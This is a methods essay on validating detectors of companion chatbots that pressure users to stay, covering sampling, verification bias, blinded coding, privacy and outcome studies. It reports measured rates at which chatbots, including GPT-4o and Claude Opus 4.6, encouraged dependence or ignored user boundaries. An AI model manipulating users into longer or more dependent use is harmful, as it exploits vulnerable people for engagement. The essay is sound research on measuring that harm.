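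A test set drawn from a very large archive of real conversations can still be small and selected. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *EUDAIMONIA*, wanted realistic messages for testing whether chatbots encourage intimacy, dependence or long conversations. They started with about 1.4 million English conversations from WildChat, and a small language model classified 560,969 of them as casual chat. They then used three increasingly capable models to find replies that broke one of their design rules. This left 1,047 candidates, and they kept 322 opening messages after removing duplicates and unsuitable messages.

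These 322 messages came from users, but they cover only problems that all three models recognised. Their number can't be used to estimate how common such problems are, because each filtering stage discards an unknown number of true cases.

Huang and colleagues added 647 messages that language models had rewritten from real ones to make a violation more likely. They showed seven annotators pairs of real and rewritten messages and asked them to pick the real one. For the rewrites that passed a filter for naturalness, the annotators were right only 29% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Unless there were very few pairs, the annotators had noticed some difference and taken it as a sign that the rewrite was real. The researchers instead conclude that people could not tell the two apart.

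The two kinds of message also gave different results for some chatbots. On the real messages, GPT-4o broke the rules in 34.8% of checks and Claude Opus 4.6 in 36.8%. The order reversed on the rewritten messages, with GPT-4o at 42.2% and Claude Opus 4.6 at 28.1%. Across all 26 models, the two sets of rates were closely correlated (0.92). The rewritten messages are therefore adequate for a rough ranking, but the rate they give for a particular chatbot could differ from its rate on real messages.

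### What each design establishes

| Study | Source of the conversations | What people labelled | What the design can estimate | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AICompanionBench* | Replika screenshots that users posted and models had flagged | Every excerpt, with the models' answers in view | How judges compare on suspicious excerpts | Cases that the filter missed |
| Akpinar and colleagues | Replika excerpts, DelusionEval and WildChat | Flagged replies from the first two | Precision on those two sources | Sensitivity on any real conversation |
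| Nguyen and colleagues | Transcripts donated by 110 adults | Every user message | Sensitivity for the more common behaviours | Other users, and precision at natural frequency |
| *Who's in Charge?* | One week of Claude traffic | Not applicable to the flag rates themselves | How often a classifier flags ordinary use | Flag rates alone do not give true prevalence |
| Huang and colleagues | Selected and rewritten WildChat messages | A sample of quality checks | How chatbots compare on difficult messages | How often the problems arise in ordinary use |

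The precision from the Replika excerpts, the sensitivity from the donated transcripts and the flag rate from the Claude traffic can't be meaningfully combined. They come from different detectors designed to flag different things, and two of the detectors examined opposite sides of the conversation. For example, a precision of 76% for flags on a chatbot's replies can't correct a count of vulnerable users.

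The Microsoft study has the most direct evidence on whether success on synthetic text carries over to real text, because it applied the same detectors to both. The cascade's precision held up fairly well, but most of the linear model's flags on Replika were wrong, even though the two had been only about ten points apart on the synthetic test. A developer who had seen only the synthetic results would have had little reason to expect the linear model to do so badly.

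## What a fair validation study requires

A fair test of the "pressure to stay" detector needs real replies from the app where the company will use it, and people who label them without knowing what the detector decided. The sixty golden examples can still serve as a first check. The plan below is for a companion app with adult users who write in English.

### Fixing the claim, the codebook and the detector

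The team begins by writing down the claim it hopes to make. Medical researchers do the same when they follow the EQUATOR Network's *The STARD reporting checklist*, which has 30 items for studies of diagnostic tests, including the test's intended use. A suitable claim, which a study could prove wrong, might be that the detector finds at least 75% of the replies that trained coders would call pressure to stay, and that at least half of its flags are correct. The team could not test the claim that "the detector identifies relational harm" until it had decided which harm it meant and how many errors it would accept.

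The codebook has to define when an invitation to continue becomes pressure. MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* reports that, across ten models tested in simulated conversations, the models avoided soliciting continued engagement only 1.7% of the time in emotional conversations. If the codebook counted every such invitation as pressure, nearly every emotional conversation would be a true case, and there would be almost no negative cases for the detector to distinguish from them.

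The team tries out the codebook and the detector on a pilot set, which it doesn't use again. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026), a set of questions for people who use LLM judges, recommends that the pilot set combine a random sample with difficult cases. It also recommends that researchers disclose which models and prompts they tried, with the results if possible.

After the pilot, the team freezes the codebook and every setting of the detector, including the model version, the prompt, the threshold and the treatment of unreadable answers. If the team adjusts the threshold after seeing the labels, it needs new labels to test the result. A commercial model is hard to freeze because its owner may update or withdraw it without notice. The team can run such a model on the whole sample within a few days and save every answer, but it may not be able to run the same version again,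 whereas it can keep a copy of an openly available model.

### Drawing users, then replies

The team draws users at random from everyone who used the app in a given month, then draws conversations from each of them. Drawing replies directly from the app's traffic would also be random, but the heaviest users would dominate the sample. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked people to talk to ChatGPT every day for four weeks. The heaviest user averaged 28 minutes a day, and the lightest averaged one minute.

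If the team samples the same number of replies from each user, it has to give heavy users' replies more weight to describe the app's traffic as a whole. Unweighted figures describe the average user's experience, which may be just as interesting. The team should state which of the two its figures describe.

Malhotra and Indrayan (2010), in *A simple nomogram for sample size for estimating sensitivity and specificity*, give the standard formula for the number of items that a random sample needs:

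*n* = 1.96² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) / (margin² × prevalence)

Suppose the team expects a sensitivity of 80% and wants to estimate it to within 10 percentage points. Without the prevalence term, the formula gives 62 true cases. At a prevalence of 1%, the team would have to label about 6,200 replies to find that many. Halving the margin to 5 points quadruples both numbers, to about 246 cases and 24,600 replies. Researchers often skip this calculation. Malhotra and Indrayan cite a survey of 40 diagnostic accuracy studies in ophthalmology journals, only one of which reported a sample-size calculation.

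The team could test a narrower claim with fewer replies. If it studied only replies that come straight after a goodbye, and 10% of those contained pressure, 620 would be enough. But the result would not cover a chatbot that starts pleading before the user has mentioned leaving.

### Labelling flags and non-flags

Most of the 6,200 replies would be harmless, so the team might prefer a two-phase design. The team would run the detector on a large random sample, have coders label some of the flagged replies and some of the unflagged ones, and then scale the results up to the full sample. The table gives an example with 100,000 replies.

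| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Replies in the sample | 2,000 | 98,000 |
| Replies that coders label | 300 | 2,000 |
| True cases among those | 180 (60%) | 4 (0.2%) |
| Estimated true cases in the sample | 1,200 | 196 |

Estimated sensitivity is 1,200 / (1,200 + 196), or 86%. Precision is 60%, prevalence is 1.4% and specificity is 99.2%.

Without the scaling, the team would pool the labelled replies, find that the detector had caught 180 of 184 cases, and report a sensitivity of 98%. Medical researchers call this verification bias, and it arises when people who test positive are more likely to have the result checked. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give a hypothetical example in which doctors biopsy 75 of 100 patients with abnormal scans but only 40 of 400 with normal ones. The biopsied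 patients alone suggest a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 58%, but correcting for the bias changes these figures to 57% and 91%.

But the corrected figure can depend on very few people. In the same example, sensitivity would be 77% if two of the 40 biopsied patients with normal scans had cancer, and 87% if one did. Cronin and Vickers found the same weakness in a published study of a cervical cancer test, where a single missed case would have reduced the corrected sensitivity from the reported 100% to 70%.

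The detector's estimated sensitivity of 86% depends on just four missed cases, found in a sample of 2,000 unflagged replies. The 95% confidence interval for that rate is about 0.05% to 0.5%, so the 98,000 unflagged replies could contain between 53 and 502 missed cases. From that uncertainty alone, the sensitivity could be between about 70% and 96%. The uncertainty about the flagged replies matters much less, since it would move the estimate only between 85% and 87%.

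A simple random sample of 2,300 replies would need the same number of labels and give an interval for sensitivity about as wide. The two-phase design does improve the estimate of precision here, because coders label 300 flags instead of about 46. To narrow the interval for sensitivity, the team has to find more of the missed cases.

It can do this by dividing the unflagged replies into groups (strata) according to how close the detector came to flagging them. For an LLM judge, the team could use the share of repeated calls that returned "pressure" as the score. Suppose that 150 of the 196 missed cases are among the 8,000 unflagged replies with the highest scores. If coders label 700 of those replies and 1,300 of the remaining 90,000, the standard error of the estimated number of missed cases falls from about 98 to 70. Without strata, the team would need almost 4,000 labels to get the same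 standard error.

The scores don't have to be accurate probabilities. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) explains that the estimate is valid as long as researchers sample at random within each stratum and weight the strata by size. Poor scores only make the method less efficient. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) reports a simulation of a rare category in which stratified sampling reduced the spread of the sensitivity estimates from 0.034 to 0.014.

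Even so, rare cases can remain hard to find. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) used an LLM to look for rule violations in records of AI agents at work. The study aimed to check 25 flagged and 25 unflagged records for each benchmark, but it struggled to reach its target of 100 confirmed violations, and its intervals for sensitivity were wide.

### Several cases from one user

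All these intervals assume that the replies are independent. But a chatbot may use the same pet phrase with one user every night, and a detector that misses it once will probably miss it every time. The design effect measures how much information this costs:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ

Here *m* is the number of cases per user, and ρ measures how similar the detector's results are within one user. It is 0 if the result on one case does not help predict the results on the user's other cases, and 1 if the detector always catches either all of a user's cases or none. The effective sample size is the total number of cases divided by the design effect.

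Suppose 38 of the team's 62 true cases come from five users, and the other 24 each come from a different user. Nguyen and colleagues' donated transcripts were about as uneven. When users contribute different numbers of cases, *m* is averaged over cases instead of users, which here gives about 5. If ρ is 0.3, the design effect is about 2.2, so the 62 cases carry as much information as 28 independent ones. The margin of error grows from 10 to 15 percentage points, and the team would need roughly 140 cases with the same pattern to bring it back to 10. Recruiting more users helps more than reading further into the same conversations, because it adds cases without raising *m*.

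Clustering makes the two-phase estimate even less certain. If all four missed cases came from one user, they would in effect be one failure, and the true interval would be wider than 70% to 96%.

### Blinded coders

At least three coders label the 2,300 replies in random order. They see the conversation before each reply but not the detector's labels. They also shouldn't know that the detector flagged about one in eight of the replies, since they might then look for a certain number of cases.

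The same coders should label the replies the detector flags and those it doesn't. If clinicians read the flagged replies and students read the rest, the two groups are held to different standards. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that using a better standard for positive results than for negative ones inflates both sensitivity and specificity. In one study of scans for blood clots in the lung, 57 of 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans had the standard follow-up, while the other 74 had a different check.

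Coders' mistakes matter most among the unflagged replies. If coders wrongly marked one harmless reply in 500, they would produce four apparent missed cases in 2,000 replies even if the detector had missed nothing. The team should have other coders relabel each apparent missed case, mixed in with replies that nobody had marked. The team can also use the coders' labels to compare the detector with individual coders, for example with the alternative annotator test.

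### Lookalikes, other behaviours and groups of users

Coders also note whether each reply contains something that resembles pressure, such as affection, a role-played plea or a reminder the user requested. The team can then measure how often the detector mistakes each of these for pressure.

Suppose that 105 of the 120 false alarms in the example were affectionate replies, and that 88 of the 1,996 harmless unflagged replies were affectionate too. If we scale these counts up to the full sample, the detector would have flagged about 700 of 5,000 harmless affectionate replies, or 14%, but only 0.1% of the other harmless replies. A company that blocked flagged replies would therefore make its chatbot noticeably colder. The overall specificity of 99.2% does not show this problem, because most of the replies were neither affectionate nor pressuring.

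If the detector covers several behaviours, each needs its own sample size. For a behaviour with a prevalence of 0.1%, 6,200 random replies would contain only about six true cases. *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel* describes a trial of a test for several infections at once. The trial's planners assumed an average prevalence of 10%, which did not ensure enough patients with the rarer infections, so the protocol allowed them to add archived and artificially prepared specimens. A team studying chatbots could likewise fill gaps with constructed examples, provided that it reported those results separately.

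A validation study should also check whether the detector works equally well for different groups of users. Chehbouni and colleagues note that safety classifiers are known to be biased against some groups, including Black and queer online communities. A detector of pressure might be less accurate for people who write in a second language or who use the app mainly for role-play. To estimate sensitivity within 10 percentage points for each of four groups, the team needs 62 independent cases from each, or 248 in total. If it can't collect that many, it should publish the figures for each group with their wide intervals and not claim that the detector works equally well for everyone.

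### Access to private conversations

Users tell companion chatbots about their health, their sex lives and their families, and the people they describe never agreed to take part in a study. Researchers therefore need ways to limit who reads these conversations.

Researchers can ask users to donate their conversations, after removing anything they would rather not share. They can also give volunteers new accounts, as Fang and colleagues did, so that researchers never receive a user's earlier history. Participants in that trial gave explicit consent to the use of their conversations, and staff at OpenAI removed personal details before passing the data to researchers at MIT. The drawback of new accounts for this study is that a chatbot with a week of someone's history may pressure them differently from one with two years of it.

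Researchers can also run the detector on their own machines, as Nguyen and colleagues did. But if the company's detector uses a commercial model, tests of a local substitute won't show how the company's detector performs. Independent researchers can instead work inside the company's systems, where the messages already are. They should draw the sample themselves, since outsiders couldn't tell whether the company had left out embarrassing conversations. They would then label the sample in a secure environment and take out only the counts.

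Donated conversations may be a biased sample, because people who agree to share them may differ from those who refuse, and those with the most troubling conversations may be the least willing. Suppose half of the invited users donate, the detector catches 86% of the cases among them, and the other half have just as many cases. Sensitivity across all invited users could be anywhere from 43%, if the detector catches none of the other half's cases, to 93%, if it catches them all. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* uses bounds of this kind for outputs that nobody has checked.

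Such extremes are unlikely, and the team can look for signs of a difference by comparing donors with non-donors on age, time spent in the app and answers to a short survey. If the company already runs the detector on all traffic, it can also publish each group's flag rate without anyone reading the non-donors' messages. Similar rates are mildly reassuring, but the detector could still miss a larger share of cases in one group than in the other.

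### The case for synthetic and public data

Some researchers may conclude that nobody should read private conversations to test a detector. A leaked conversation can hurt someone far more than a wrong label on a goodbye message, and using invented conversations avoids that risk. Researchers can also publish an invented test set, so that others can check the result or try a new detector on the same items. Collections of publicly posted conversations have some of the same advantages, although someone who posted a screenshot on Reddit to amuse other Replika users didn't agree to its use in a test set.

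If the constructed replies are varied and include lookalikes, and several blinded coders label them, the team can usefully report that the detector applies the codebook about as well as trained coders do on replies of that kind. The team can also compare two detectors and find their weaknesses. MIT Media Lab acknowledges this limit in ImpactBench, whose scores describe behaviour under a controlled stress test. The researchers state that the scores neither estimate how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary use nor directly measure its effects on users.

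A validation study that uses synthetic data still needs human coders. ImpactBench's automated judge matched the majority label of an outside expert panel in 83.3% of cases, with a kappa of 0.667. Agreement among the experts varied by behaviour, with Krippendorff's alpha ranging from 0.121 to 0.538.

The privacy argument is strongest while a detector is still a research project. Once a company runs it on everyone's messages, software is already processing those conversations, and a wrong flag may block a reply or trigger a warning. Having coders read 2,300 replies from people who agreed to it is a small intrusion by comparison. A sensible approach would be to reject the weaker detectors first, using synthetic and public data, and then ask for private conversations only to test the one the company intends to deploy.

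### What happens to users later

Even a detector that agrees perfectly with coders might flag replies that do users no harm. To find out whether flagged replies harm users, researchers have to follow users over time. The trial by Fang and colleagues didn't test a detector of pressure, but its outcome measures would suit such a study. Fang and colleagues randomly assigned participants to use ChatGPT in one of three modes (text, neutral voice or engaging voice) and to have one of three types of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended), which made nine combinations. They measured four outcomes every week.

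| Outcome | Questionnaire | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | UCLA Loneliness Scale, 8 items | 1 to 4 |
| Contact with friends and family | Lubben Social Network Scale, 6 items | 0 to 5 |
| Emotional dependence on the chatbot | "Craving" part of the Affective Dependence Scale, adapted to chatbots | 1 to 5 |
| Problematic use | Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale | 1 to 5 |

For the goodbye detector, researchers could calculate the share of each user's goodbyes in the first two weeks that received a flagged reply, then test whether that share predicts the outcomes at week four and later. They should add a more direct measure by asking users before a session how long they mean to stay. They also need each user's starting level on the outcomes, because loneliness at the start of the trial strongly predicted loneliness at the end, and lonely users may also say goodbye in ways that draw more pleading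 replies.

Fang and colleagues adjusted most of their comparisons for time spent with the chatbot. Doing so in the main analysis here would be a mistake. Pressure to stay is supposed to work by keeping people in the conversation, so comparing users with equal time would remove part of the effect the researchers want to measure.

A correlation between flags and later loneliness would be predictive evidence for the detector, but it wouldn't show that the pressure to stay caused the loneliness. People who spent more time with ChatGPT ended the trial lonelier and more dependent, but nobody had assigned them to do so. To test the cause, a company could randomly give half its users a version of the chatbot that doesn't press them to stay. This is easier to justify than adding pressure to a chatbot that has none. If the flag rate fell in that group and its users then found it easier to leave, that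 would support both the detector and the claim that the pressure matters.

Such a trial has to be large. The engaging voice and the text version differed by 0.11 points on the dependence scale, and participants' scores had a standard deviation of about 0.73 after the first week. A simple comparison needs about 690 users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small. Adjusting for starting levels would reduce that number, but dropout raises it. Of the 2,539 people who enrolled in the trial, 981 completed it, and at that rate each group would have to start with about 1,800 users.

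If following everyone costs too much, researchers can use a two-phase design here too. In *Evaluating predictive screening for children's post-injury mental health*, researchers screened 290 children and followed all 85 who screened as at risk, but only the first 92 who screened as low-risk. They corrected for the children they hadn't followed. Choosing the low-risk children at random would have been safer, because later ones may have differed from the first 92.

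One result from the ChatGPT trial shows why studies need to measure outcomes separately. An automated classifier found that the chatbot ignored the user's boundaries in 14.2% of messages with the engaging voice and 3.2% in text. Yet users of the engaging voice were less emotionally dependent at the end than users of text, after adjustment for time. Fang and colleagues suggest that the voice version may have cut people off before they finished speaking, and speech and text differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't show that ignoring boundaries is harmless. But someone who had only the classifier's results would probably have expected users of the engaging voice to be more dependent.

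### After an update

A validation result applies to one detector and one chatbot, and either may change within months. The flag rate alone can't show whether the detector still works. Suppose the company updates its chatbot, and flags fall from 2,000 to 1,000 per 100,000 replies, with precision still at 60%. The new chatbot may rely less on guilt and more on curiosity, which the detector often misses. If coders now found missed cases in 0.8% of unflagged replies instead of 0.2%, the estimated total would be 1,392 cases, almost the same as before the update, and sensitivity would have fallen from 86% to 43%. The company would then be wrong to announce, based on the drop in flags, that it had halved the pressure on its users.

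The team therefore has to label new replies, including unflagged ones, after any change to the chatbot, the detector's model or the platform. It should also do so at regular intervals, because users change too. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) is about this kind of routine check, in which a team collects a new batch at fixed intervals but can label only a small part of it. Between checks, the team can rerun the golden examples.

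### Reporting standards

Researchers who follow the EQUATOR Network's checklist report how they chose participants, whether they fixed the cut-offs in advance, who was blinded to what, and how they handled unclear results. They also report the numbers of true and false positives and negatives, with confidence intervals. Sounderajah, Guni and Liu (2025), in *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*, introduced a version with 18 new or modified items. According to *The STARD-AI checklist*, these items cover who annotated the data and whether the data reflect how common the condition is in the population where people will use the test. The sixty goodbye messages do not reflect that prevalence.

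QUADAS is for people who review other researchers' studies. The University of Bristol recommends its latest version for systematic reviews. As *QUADAS-3* (Whiting, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2026) describes, reviewers first define an ideal trial for their question. They then judge each accuracy estimate separately, because one study may contain both a sound estimate and a biased one.

*Magnetic Resonance Imaging for Diagnosis of Mandibular Involvement* lists questions from the previous version, QUADAS-2. One is whether the researchers avoided a case-control design, and a test on golden examples would fail it. Another is whether every patient received the reference standard. The two-phase study would fail that one, so a reviewer would have to check that the team sampled the unlabelled replies at random and weighted the results.

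*LLJ Cards* covers the judge itself. Its 45 questions include the model's version and the date of access, whose values the criteria reflect, what harm wrong scores could cause, and whether anyone should measure the concept at all. The medical checklists don't include that last question, because they start from a condition that doctors already want to detect. But *LLJ Cards* has no question about sample size and doesn't require the four counts, so a study of a relational-harm detector would do best to use it with STARD-AI. Using both wouldn't fix a poor design, since a team could fill in both forms truthfully for the sixty golden examples.

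### Claims and the evidence they need

| Claim | Least evidence |
|---|---|
| The detector handles clear cases | Golden examples whose labels nearly everyone accepts |
| It applies the codebook as trained coders do | Labels from several blinded coders on varied replies with lookalikes, which may be synthetic or public |
| Most of its flags on this app are correct | Labels on a random sample of flags from the app |
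| It catches most cases on this app | The same, plus labels on enough unflagged replies to give a narrow interval |
| A certain share of the app's replies press users to stay | Labels on flagged and unflagged replies from randomly drawn users, weighted to match the app's traffic |
| It works equally well for different groups | Enough true cases and harmless replies from each group |
| It still works after an update | New labels on flagged and unflagged replies from after the update |
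| Flags predict worse outcomes for users | Repeated outcome measures for users with many and few flags, adjusted for starting levels |
| The flagged behaviour harms users | A randomised comparison of chatbots that differ only in that behaviour, with outcomes measured over time |
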